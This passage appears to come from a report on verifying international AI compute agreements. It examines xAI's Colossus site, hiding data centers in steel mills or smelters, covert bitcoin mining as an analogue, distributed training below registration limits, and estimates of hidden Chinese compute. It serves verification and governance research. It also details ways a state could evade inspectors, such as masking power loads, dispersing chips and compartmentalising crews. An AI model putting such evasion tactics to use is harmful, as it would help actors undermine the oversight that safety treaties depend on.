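These are estimates from satellite images, company statements and official filings. The dip in September 2025 seems to be due to the cooling work, because the chips were still on site. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's compute.

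Using an existing building saves time more than money. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of a data center's capital cost, and they cost the same in an old building as in a new one.

### What the factory lacked

The *2025 xAI Update* (2025) from MLGW, the city's utility, describes a 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main that were at the building before xAI arrived. xAI paid for a larger connection to the gas main and drew water from the existing water main, and a satellite analyst would learn little from either.

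Electricity was the problem, because the substation next door could supply only 8 megawatts, about a twentieth of what the reference facility needs. xAI asked the utility for 150 megawatts and then for another 150. In January 2025 the utility was still working on the first request, according to Fortune (2025), although the chips had been running since September. The full 150 megawatts arrived on 1 May, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). To fill the gap, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It also installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries, which don't generate power but help the site keep running through outages and hours of peak demand.

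Generating power on site makes a data center much hotter. A small gas turbine turns perhaps 35 percent of its fuel energy into electricity, so

fuel energy = 150 megawatts ÷ 0.35 ≈ 430 megawatts.

About 280 megawatts of heat leaves through the exhaust stacks at several hundred degrees, and the other 150 megawatts leaves through the cooling equipment after the chips have used it as electricity. The reference facility would release almost three times as much heat as it would on grid power, mostly from a few very hot points.

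Power capacity was easier to estimate from the new substations than from the cooling equipment. The utility had planned the second substation at 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that the third was about the same size and inferred that it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's plans. Estimates based on the cooling units ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

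### The turbines in infrared

Residents noticed the turbines before any analyst did. At least 16 were on the site by 12 June 2024, a week after the announcement, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. Together they could generate 105 megawatts. On 1 August a legal group asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, and the department had none, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

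The law center's flight in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. Memphis mayor Paul Young then said that only 15 were on and that the others were stored there. An idle turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph, so the law center arranged a second flight in late April with a thermal camera. The camera showed 33 turbines giving off large amounts of heat, according to PC Gamer's *Musk's Colossus data center for Grok is at the centre of an environmental row*.

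The images record one moment, so they do not show how many turbines ran on other days. But the mayor's figure also looks too low for the site's power needs. At the average size of the first 16, fifteen turbines would supply about 100 megawatts, while Epoch AI puts the computing equipment alone at 278 megawatts that spring. The later turbines may have been larger, and the grid supplied some power, but the gap is wide. A verifier could make the same comparison at any site that generates its own electricity.

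xAI's side argued that it needed no permits. Willison (2025) quotes the company's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, as saying that "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year". The county health department also called the turbines exempt, without explaining which exemption applied, and in July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15. A local board dismissed the law center's appeal that December as moot. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the general argument, writing that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources.

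Accounts differ on why xAI removed the extra turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in May 2025 that xAI was removing about half of them because grid power had arrived. The law center credits a legal notice it sent in June for the NAACP, a civil rights group, after which xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines. The grid power and the notice may both have contributed.

The dispute moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a turbine site to power a second data center. According to court documents that Pallone cites, 18 turbines were there by 29 August 2025. The law center says the first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. State regulators had known since August, but the public took more than two months to notice the power station, even though nobody was hiding it. The site has since grown to at least 60 turbines with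 a capacity of 1,445 megawatts. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports on thermal drone footage of it.

Aircraft and drones did most of this work, and a state with an undeclared facility would not let them fly. The HotSat-2 satellite might now show which rows are hot, but perhaps not individual machines. Satellites can also measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas in turbine exhaust. A study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide around Memphis rose 3 percent after xAI arrived, but a rise that small would be hard to detect without knowing when and where to look.

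### An open site with a known address

Colossus is weak evidence about concealment because xAI did not try to hide it. The company announced the project, Musk posted the chip counts, and the utility published a satellite image with the substations marked. The case therefore cannot show whether anyone would have found the site without these disclosures. The earliest visible change was a road at a factory in an industrial park, which few analysts would have examined closely.

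xAI also cared about speed above almost everything else. That is why the turbines and the first chillers stood in the open. A state that could wait for a permanent power supply might show less, but it would give observers more time. The 122 days are therefore a fair guide to how fast a company can work with willing suppliers and a cooperative city, and a poor guide to how long a covert project would take.

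The case shows that an ordinary factory lacks the electricity a data center needs. Electrolux's hall had the space, water and gas, but only a small fraction of the power. Some neighbours in the same industrial park, including the steelmaker Nucor, use far more, which suggests that a plant like theirs would hide a data center better.

### Computing inside a smelter or steel mill

A large smelter or steel mill already has high-voltage lines and a substation, and it normally uses hundreds of megawatts. A state that put chips there would not need a row of turbines or a concealed cable like the one at Tarmiya. The power line would be in plain view, but it would not prove that the site held a data center, because a working smelter or mill would need the same line.

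The table compares three sites that each use 150 megawatts on average. It uses round industry figures: a tonne of aluminium takes 14 megawatt-hours to make, a tonne of steel from an electric furnace takes half a megawatt-hour, and a truck carries 30 tonnes.

| | Data center | Aluminium smelter | Electric steel mill | Can a satellite see the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Steady over days, with quick swings during training | Almost flat, day and night | Rises and falls with each batch, about once an hour | No |
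| Process temperature | Cooling water at 30–50 °C | About 960 °C | About 1,600 °C | Often, in infrared |
| Raw materials | None once the chips are in | 180,000 tonnes of alumina and 40,000 of carbon a year | 2.9 million tonnes of scrap a year | Yes, in yards and at docks |
| Output | Data | 94,000 tonnes a year | 2.6 million tonnes a year | Partly, if metal is stacked outdoors |
| Traffic | A few vans and trucks a day | About 30 truckloads a day | About 500 truckloads a day, much of it by rail or ship | Yes, with frequent images |
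| Cooling | Large units running all the time | Mostly air rising through the roof | Cooling towers for the furnace and casting | Yes |

A smelter's electricity use resembles a data center's, so even a meter on the power line might reveal little. But smelters need few cooling towers, so a new row of them would look out of place. Cooling towers are normal at a steel mill, but a meter there would show the data center's steady 150 megawatts beneath the furnace's hourly swings. Satellite images show cooling towers but not meter readings, so the steel mill is probably the better disguise from above. It would be a worse environment for chips, though, because arc furnaces throw off dust and disturb the local power supply.

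Batteries like those in Memphis could smooth out the quick swings in power use during a training run, which would make the load pattern a less reliable clue. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements can reliably show what even a known set of chips is doing if a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer.

Heat is a better clue, mainly when it is missing. Surfaces at several hundred degrees glow in short-wave infrared, which Sentinel-2 records at 20-metre resolution. A working steel mill shows such hot spots when it pours slag or moves fresh metal outdoors. If the hot spots stop for months while the cooling towers keep running, something else is using the power. A closed smelter with live transformers would be just as suspicious, so verifiers should keep a list of closed plants as well as working ones.

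It is harder to catch a plant that keeps working at a reduced rate. Take a smelter with a supply of 500 megawatts, which could make about 313,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. If 150 megawatts went to chips instead, output would fall to 219,000 tonnes:

missing metal = 150 megawatts × 8,760 hours ÷ 14 ≈ 94,000 tonnes.

At an assumed price of $2,500 a tonne, the state would give up about $235 million of aluminum a year, a tolerable loss compared with the $2.5 billion cost of the chips. An analyst could look for a drop in alumina shipments. Smelting cells also stand in long, narrow sheds, and a high-resolution thermal image might show that one shed had gone cold. Neither sign would be proof, because smelters also shut down lines when electricity is expensive or aluminum prices are low.

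The method fails for smaller clusters. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, or 2 percent of that smelter's power supply, and the resulting drop in metal output would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The remaining signs would be a modest set of cooling units and anything the plant's workers said.

The argument for hiding compute in heavy industry is sound for power supply but much weaker for cooling, and a cluster of the reference size would require either a visible cut in the plant's output or a visible increase in its power supply. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A steel mill has an innocent reason to have the cooling equipment and the substation. The generators would give the site away, but a covert operator might leave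 them out and accept the risk of an outage. Epoch AI finds that some of the largest AI sites already have backup capacity far below their peak power.

### A hundred false alarms

Analysts cannot study every industrial site in a country closely, so they would need a quick first test, and even a good one produces mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 ordinary industrial sites and five hidden data centers. A search flags 90 percent of the hidden ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then flags 4.5 hidden sites on average and 100 ordinary ones:

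share of flags that are right = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 100) ≈ 4 percent.

An inspector who demanded entry to every flagged site would be wrong about 96 times in 100. One mistaken suspicion, at Kumchang-ri, caused enough trouble that no agreement is likely to survive a hundred of them. The same search of a million buildings would raise 10,000 false alarms for the same five sites.

The search is still worth doing because it reduces 10,005 candidates to about 105. Sharp images of 105 sites cost little, and an analyst can check each one for cooling units, transformers and stockpiles. If this second check keeps 90 percent of the hidden data centers and only 5 percent of the other sites, inspectors get a reasonable list of about nine sites, four of which are hidden data centers.

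The second check helps this much only if its errors differ from those of the first. A steel mill with a big substation and a row of cooling towers may be mistaken for a data center both times, as may every other mill of the same design. Analysts would do better to check something else the second time, such as whether scrap goes in and steel comes out.

The 90 percent detection rate is the least certain number in the example. Anyone can measure the false alarm rate by running the search on ordinary factories, but measuring the detection rate requires a collection of hidden data centers, and the available examples were built openly. A site that the search passes over has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a hidden data center, down from 1 in 2,000, but only if the 90 percent is right.

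### Software that searches images

There is little direct evidence on automated recognition of data centers. Clymer's classifier missed the smaller sites and was tested on only a small sample. Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for permits and other documents, but as of December 2026 it describes its satellite image searches as manual.

Software can search large areas for other kinds of building, such as brick kilns. In *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia, at about 15 centimetres per pixel. They built a model that uses the layout and direction of a kiln's parts, and compared it with general-purpose models for satellite images and with a more traditional remote sensing method. They found that the approaches had complementary strengths, so combining them might work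 best.

If each tile has the usual 256 pixels on a side, the whole set covers only about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly the size of the silo field at Yumen. Searching a large country at that resolution would take thousands of times as many tiles, and someone would have to buy the images. A practical search would start with lower-resolution images and look closely only at large buildings near high-capacity power lines.

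Kilns are also easier to detect than data centers. They stand in the open, share a few standard shapes, and are numerous enough to train a model well. Data center designs vary by company and climate, and a converted factory still looks like a factory. A model trained on purpose-built American campuses might have missed Colossus before its turbines and chillers arrived, and could do worse on a data hall inside a steel mill.

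Such software makes mistakes that a person would not, and someone may be able to fool it deliberately. Verifiers should therefore have analysts check the sites it flags and a random sample of those it does not.

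## Covert bitcoin mines and distributed training across many small halls

A state that has no suitable steel mill, or does not want to risk keeping all its chips at one site, could spread them over many small halls. There is no public evidence that any government has done this with AI chips, but bitcoin miners have done it with mining machines, and several governments have tried to stop them.

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at an arithmetic puzzle, and whoever guesses right earns new coins. Like AI chips, the machines run around the clock and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. China had more of these machines than any other country until its government banned mining in June 2021.

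### China's share before and after the ban

University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China had 69.3 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in the first four months of 2020, according to Fortune (2021). By May 2021 its share was 44 percent, according to PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the share at practically zero in July and August 2021, just after the ban. It was 22.29 percent in September, second only to the United States, and 21.11 percent in January 2022.

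The Cambridge figures imply that Chinese machines, which did a fifth of the world's mining, made about 40 billion billion guesses a second that January. At an assumed 60 joules per trillion guesses, this hidden computing would have drawn about 2,400 megawatts, as much as 16 reference facilities.

The estimates are based on miners' network addresses. A miner working alone would rarely earn a reward, so most join pools that share the rewards. Four pools gave the Cambridge researchers summaries of where their members connected from. A miner who connects through a relay in another country appears to be in that country. The same data put 3.06 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97 percent in Ireland, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either.

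They also doubt the sudden jump in September, because nobody could find or build that many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped. They suggest that these miners first used foreign relays to hide from the authorities, then switched to relays inside China as they grew more confident. Nearby relays are also more profitable, since a slow connection can make a miner lose the reward.

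The totals fit this explanation. From August to September the world's mining rose by about 16 billion billion guesses a second, but China's reported mining rose by 30 billion billion, so the amount reported outside China must have fallen by about 14 billion billion. Some machines abroad may have shut down, but a change of relays would produce the same drop. The reported share of zero for China was almost certainly wrong, and a fifth is probably closer to the truth, though nobody checked either figure by visiting sites.

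A later Cambridge report placed more than 75 percent of mining in the United States, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). But the report drew on a survey, which illegal miners have good reason not to answer, so it may undercount them.

Bitcoin has a public ledger, from which anyone can calculate how much mining is happening worldwide. If a country's miners disappear from view but the total recovers, they must still be operating somewhere. AI training leaves no such public record, so verifiers would have no total to compare with the sites they knew about.

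### How police find mines

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays for the electricity and the taxes, but many operators steal the electricity. The national utility identified 13,827 premises where miners did this between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at $1.1 billion, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). Raids since 2022 have led to 629 arrests and the seizure of more than 75,000 machines, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). At about three kilowatts each, those machines would draw 225 megawatts, 1.5 times as much as the reference facility. Police can evidently find dispersed computing on that scale if they have several years and the utility's help.

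Some raids begin with power records. In February 2022, police seized 135 machines from two shophouses in the town of Banting after the utility passed on suspicious meter readings, according to The Star's *Kuala Langat cops seize 135 crypto-mining rigs over electricity theft suspicions* (2022). The utility has since begun to put meters on the transformers that supply groups of customers. It can then calculate

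missing power = power leaving the transformer − power on the customers' meters − normal losses.

Smart meters and transformer meters revealed 5,133 cases of electricity theft from 2021 to 2025, according to Kosmo's *Meter pintar kesan 5,133 kes curi elektrik, kerugian RM41 juta* (2026). Each case cost the utility about $1,900 on average, compared with about $80,000 for each mining site. Most cases were therefore probably ordinary thefts, and the utility must have found most of the large mines in other ways.

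Malaysian police look for the heat from bitcoin mines by flying thermal drones over rows of shops and empty houses, and some miners have installed heat shields in response. A drone just above the roofs can pick out a single warm shop, which even the thermal-imaging satellite HotSat-2 might not be able to do.

Neighbours find mines too. On the last day of 2025, police in the state of Perlis raided seven premises after members of the public reported power disruptions. The mines had run for between three months and a year, according to Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026). Elsewhere, residents complained of strange bird noises, which were recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. From early 2022, miners occupied a huge, mostly empty shopping mall overlooking the Strait of Malacca, and they left only after a video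 of the operation spread on TikTok.

Iran licenses some mines and searches for unlicensed ones. It used spies to look for machines in homes and mosques in 2021, and by June 2026 it was offering rewards for tips, according to Combs's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). Police seized 7,556 machines in four months of that year, according to Odoğlu's *İran polisi* (2026). In December, during an electricity shortage, members of parliament amended the law to make unlicensed mining illegal, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

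An internet outage linked to the 2025 war with Israel gave the best indication of how much illegal mining the Iranian authorities were missing. National electricity demand fell by 2,400 megawatts during the outage, and the grid operator, Tavanir, attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline, Iran International reported. The war had probably closed offices and factories as well, so the true number of machines may be lower. Iran has seized 240,000 machines in all, equal to about 800 megawatts of demand, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount*.

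These raids provide little evidence about sites that a government protects. Naharnet (2024) reported signs that Iran's Revolutionary Guard may itself be mining, while Iranian media covered police raids on individual miners almost daily. A state with a covert project would control the police and the utility's records. It would also not need to steal electricity, so a transformer meter would show no missing power.

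The mines were also small. The table assumes three kilowatts per mining machine, roughly what both Iranian estimates imply. The figures for AI chips use the reference facility's ratio of power to chips.

| Site | Average number of machines | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Mines in Iran's Alborz province, 2025 | 6 | 20 kilowatts |
| Mines in Johor, Malaysia, July 2026 | 18 | 55 kilowatts |
| Mines in Perlis, December 2025 | 37 | 110 kilowatts |
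| Mines in Banting, February 2022 | 68 | 200 kilowatts |
| Largest AI cluster exempt from registration in the draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 24 kilowatts |
| One-megawatt AI hall | 670 H100-equivalents | 1,000 kilowatts |

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires states to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster just under that limit would use about as much power as one of the small Iranian mines. A one-megawatt hall would use five times as much as the largest mines in the table, so the mines hidden in shops and houses are only weak evidence that a state could hide halls of that size.

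### Why training is harder to split up

Mining is easy to disperse because the machines hardly need to exchange any data. Each machine receives a short description of the puzzle, guesses on its own and occasionally sends back a short answer. If police unplug a tenth of a miner's machines, the rest keep working and the miner earns a tenth less.

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, in many small steps. At each step, groups of chips work through different pieces of text and calculate how the parameters should change. In ordinary training, the groups must then average their results before any of them can start the next step.

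For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange sends 200 gigabytes. This takes four seconds over a fast 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data center, but almost four and a half hours over a 100-megabit-per-second home internet connection. Over the home connection, the exchanges for 10,000 steps would take five years, and a large training run may have far more steps.

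Newer methods, often called low-communication training, reduce the data sent between sites in two main ways. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges, and software compresses the changes before sending them. Some versions also let the chips keep working during the exchange. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of copies.

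### What distributed training would cost

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) presents a computer model of these losses. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group behind the draft treaty. The model assumes a well-funded developer who keeps every site below the 16-chip limit, links the sites over ordinary internet connections and trains for up to two years.

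Rahman then estimated how much hardware the developer would need to exceed three regulatory thresholds, each set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The draft treaty would ban training above its threshold. Training above the other two triggers duties such as safety testing under the European Union's AI Act and public reporting under California's SB 53.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Hardware cost | Share of the computing that counts |
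|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 78 percent |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $31 million | 23 percent |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 8 percent |

The last column combines two losses in Rahman's results. One comes from splitting the work between sites. The other comes from small sites having too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more data than is efficient. The first tenfold increase in the threshold multiplies the hardware cost by about 19, and the second increase multiplies it by more than 120.

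Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier, but the estimate at the top of the range supports this poorly. By Rahman's own measure, the $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained in a single data center with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Better training methods would improve the result, but they would improve an ordinary training run too. Rahman notes that the measure penalizes models that are only moderately overtrained too heavily, since developers often overtrain small models on purpose to make them cheaper to run.

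The estimates also rely heavily on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, then extended them by as much as 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The draft treaty's threshold is only about twice that, so the $1.6 million estimate is fairly reliable. California's threshold is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used, so the $3.8 billion estimate could be far off.

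Rahman's estimates could be too low or too high. Covenant-72B compressed its data almost ten times as much as Rahman had originally assumed, with negligible loss of quality. But more cautious assumptions about one technique for large networks would halve the estimated useful computing of a 2,000-site network. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs.

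A state with one-megawatt halls would lose less efficiency than Rahman's developer because it would need far fewer copies of the model. Rahman expects costs to rise much less steeply if the sites are larger. In one building, with its chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, the reference facility could pass the draft treaty's threshold in about seven hours and California's in 29 days. Splitting it into 150 halls would slow the training but not prevent it. Even if the split wasted three quarters of the work, the facility would pass California's threshold in four months.

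### Countermeasures

Rahman also assessed ways to catch or deter such a network and rated some separately against private groups and states. These ratings are judgements rather than results of the computer model.

A chip registry gets the highest rating against states, though it is only medium. Distributed training wastes so much computing that it needs more chips than a single data center would, so more chips would have to be missing from the registry. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are. A server at a known location would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the question and answer take two milliseconds in total, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. If many chips stopped answering, that would be a warning. Current chips lack this feature and most could not have it added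 later, so a state could use the chips it already has. Counting those chips is a problem for tracking at the national scale.

Rahman's second proposal is a limit on memory. The draft treaty originally defined a cluster only by its computing speed, so a small site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could hold a larger model without having to register. Rahman recommends that states also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100 chips. This would raise the cost of passing the EU's threshold by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. In an earlier summary, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman wrote that the limit would nearly double the cost. Either way, the extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, because they give inspectors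 more chances to find one.

Financial records could expose the chip purchases. Splitting an order for thousands of chips into small ones resembles the way criminals break up bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit, which banks already look for. Rahman thinks spending on this scale is easy to detect when the buyer is a private company in a market economy. A state can hide the money in a military budget and order its banks to keep quiet, so the records of foreign sellers would be more useful in that case.

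Whistleblowers should be more common in a dispersed project, because people have to buy, install and repair equipment at every site. Rahman suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman rates such programs high against private groups but low against states, because one country can't easily pay or protect a technician in another. Rahman's view is more cautious than the earlier summary, which described it as impossible to guarantee that nobody in such a network would talk.

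Rahman gives short-notice inspections a medium rating, citing the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other under their last nuclear arms treaty. But those inspectors visited declared bases, and inspectors looking for a hidden data center would first have to find it. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because the traffic is encrypted and a site may use no more of it than an ordinary household could.

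Rahman thinks no single measure would defeat a determined state, but several together would make such a network detectable again. That seems right for a network of thousands of tiny sites. Whether the combined measures would be enough for 150 larger sites depends mostly on how likely each site is to be found.

### The chance that no hall is found

Suppose a state splits the reference facility into 150 halls of one megawatt, and each has a 1 percent chance of discovery in a year. If the halls are independent, then

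chance that none is found = (1 − 0.01)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

Over two years, the chance that every hall stays hidden falls to 5 percent. A single site with the same 1 percent risk would have a 99 percent chance of escaping notice each year, so dispersal makes sense only if a small hall is much harder to find than one large facility. If the large facility had a 50 percent chance of discovery each year, each hall's risk would have to be below about 0.46 percent for dispersal to give the state a better chance of keeping everything secret. If the large facility's risk were 90 percent, each hall's risk could be up to 1.5 percent.

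Nobody knows how likely an AI hall is to be found in a given year, but Iran's seizures of bitcoin miners allow a very rough comparison. At the rate reported in August 2026, police would seize about 23,000 machines a year, or 2.5 percent of the 900,000 that Tavanir thought were running in 2025. If AI halls were found at that rate, 150 of them would have only a 2 percent chance of all escaping for a year. The true seizure rate may be higher, because other agencies may have taken machines too. Iran was also searching its own territory for people it wanted to catch, and a foreign inspector would have less access. But a one-megawatt hall is a much bigger target than a few machines in a house.

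The Malaysian cases don't show what share of mines police find, because no one knows how many they missed. The time police took to find the others varied widely. They reached one group of mines in Johor after about a month, while some in Perlis lasted a year.

### From one hall to the next

Real halls would not be independent of one another. The Johor operation had 71 machines in four rented premises, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). One manager and two technicians ran all four, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Anyone who followed a technician for a few days could have found every site.

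AI halls would need technicians more often than mines do. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a hall with 670 chips would have a fault about every three days. A state could give each hall its own crew, but then it would have to trust at least 150 crews. If each crew looked after ten halls, the state would need only 15, but each crew would know ten addresses.

Shared suppliers also link sites to one another, through matching equipment or a front company that signs all the leases. Malaysia's utility keeps a database of landlords and tenants it suspects of stealing power, so a name from one raid can lead to other buildings. It has also begun to check customers' fingerprints and identity cards, according to *TNB rugi RM5.14 bilion akibat kecurian elektrik*. Landlords have a reason to look inside their buildings, because the deputy energy minister has warned homeowners that they may be held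 responsible for what their tenants do (Bernama, *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year*, 2026).

Such connections can raise the chance that every hall stays hidden, if each hall's total risk stays the same. Suppose that risk is still about 1 percent a year, but half of it comes from one official who knows every address and might defect. The chance that none is found in a year rises from 22 to 47 percent, because much of the risk now comes from a single event. If the official defects, however, the state loses all 150 halls at once. In practice, a shared official or supplier would probably add to each hall's risk, which would lower the 47 percent.

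How far a discovery spreads depends on how many further halls each one leads to. With independent risks of 1 percent, inspectors would find 1.5 halls a year on average. If each discovery led to *R* more, the average total would be roughly

halls found = 1.5 ÷ (1 − *R*), for *R* below 1.

That gives three halls if *R* is 0.5 and fifteen if it is 0.9. Once *R* reaches 1, the search could reach most of the network.

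A careful state could keep *R* low by using separate crews, landlords and suppliers. The staff of one hall might not know that the others existed. Records of network traffic might lead only to a relay, as they did with the Chinese miners. Rahman warns that inspectors who find one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network. Under the draft treaty, a one-megawatt hall would at least be a violation by itself, because it is about 40 times the registration limit. But the owner of a cluster just under the limit could deny doing anything wrong.

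The remaining halls might also keep training, because newer methods can tolerate the loss of some sites. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all suspected halls at the same time. Otherwise the operators could clear out the others after the first visit, as Iraq did with its separators. Raids on scattered miners have not ended covert mining in Malaysia, where police seized another 48 machines on 10 November 2026, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*.

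Losing one or two halls a year would reduce the state's compute by only about 1 percent. The greater danger is that an agreement might treat a single undeclared hall as grounds for a much wider search. Inspectors could begin with the chips' serial numbers. If the manufacturer and dealers had kept good records, those numbers would show who bought the chips and how many more were in the same order.

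## How much compute could stay hidden

A state that spreads its chips among many halls can expect to lose a few halls. Researchers disagree about how much compute it could still hide. Rahman argues that a frontier-scale data center uses too much power and space to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect covert sites to be hard to find and would rather track chips. Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that electricity data can reveal even a cluster of 16 chips.

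These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sites and different owners.

| Source | Site | Who hides it | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | Frontier-scale data center | AI developer | Impossible to hide |
| Scher and Thiergart | 100,000 H100 chips | State | Likely detectable |
| Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 AI chips, about 6 megawatts | State | Probably possible to hide |
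| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, deliberately concealed | Party to an agreement | Impossible to rule out |
| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 H100-equivalents | State | Easiest in an industrial building, hardest under water |
| Parshall | 16 H100 chips on their own meter | Private developer | Easy to find with trusted grid data |

Much of the disagreement is about whether a state could hide a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 15 to 150 megawatts at the reference facility's ratio of power to chips. Nobody in the table thinks a state could hide a site like xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading data centers at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026. The reference facility has about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's projected total.

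Teague and colleagues rank hiding places mainly by how hard it is to build there unnoticed. A state that finishes building before an agreement takes effect avoids scrutiny during construction, the most closely watched stage. Rahman's argument depends less on detecting construction, because a finished site still draws power.

The sources also assume different rights of access. Rahman considers a government that monitors power use on its own territory and can send inspectors to a suspicious building. Scher and Thiergart consider the United States and China checking each other, so the suspected country controls its own power grid. It might not need the grid, since ship reactors could supply the power. They point out that the US Navy has at least 100 of these, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, and think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a dispersed training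 run, though not easily. Rahman is probably right about a developer hiding from its own government. For a foreign state hiding a site of the reference size, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that discovery is likely.

### An estimate for a covert Chinese project

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated how much compute could stay hidden. The estimates accompanied *AI 2040*, a scenario the group describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can audit, and they delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

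A supplement to the scenario estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that a competent Chinese effort begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

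Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, summarises the result as tracking down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent is close to the pessimistic end of the range, and the median is about half that.

All these figures describe how many chips China could divert and don't account for any search for the sites where they run. At the reference facility's power use per chip, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw 2,250 megawatts and 500,000 would draw 750. If the chips were five years newer than the H100 and efficiency kept improving at the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the power draw would fall to about 520 and 174 megawatts. Even the smaller project would then use more power than the reference facility.

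Suppose China put these newer chips in one-megawatt halls, each with an independent 1 percent chance of discovery in a year. The smaller project would have a 17 percent chance of going a year without a discovery, and the larger one about half a percent. Because using more chips makes discovery more likely, the best amount for a state to divert may be well below the most it could get. It could also keep some chips in storage, but those would add no computing power.

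The scenario's team thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents before 2040. It is more confident of this if inspectors also have tools that do not exist yet, such as reliable lie detectors. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is best read as one group's considered opinion, since nobody has data on a comparable effort.

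### The critics' replies

Some critics think the estimate makes covert projects look more worrying than they are. One puts the chance that spies would uncover such a project at more than 70 percent and expects other states to bomb it once they know. The critic argues that a government frightened enough of AI to sign the deal would not take that risk. The critic adds that a covert AI would need factories, robots or weapons to give its owner power over other states, and those would be visible.

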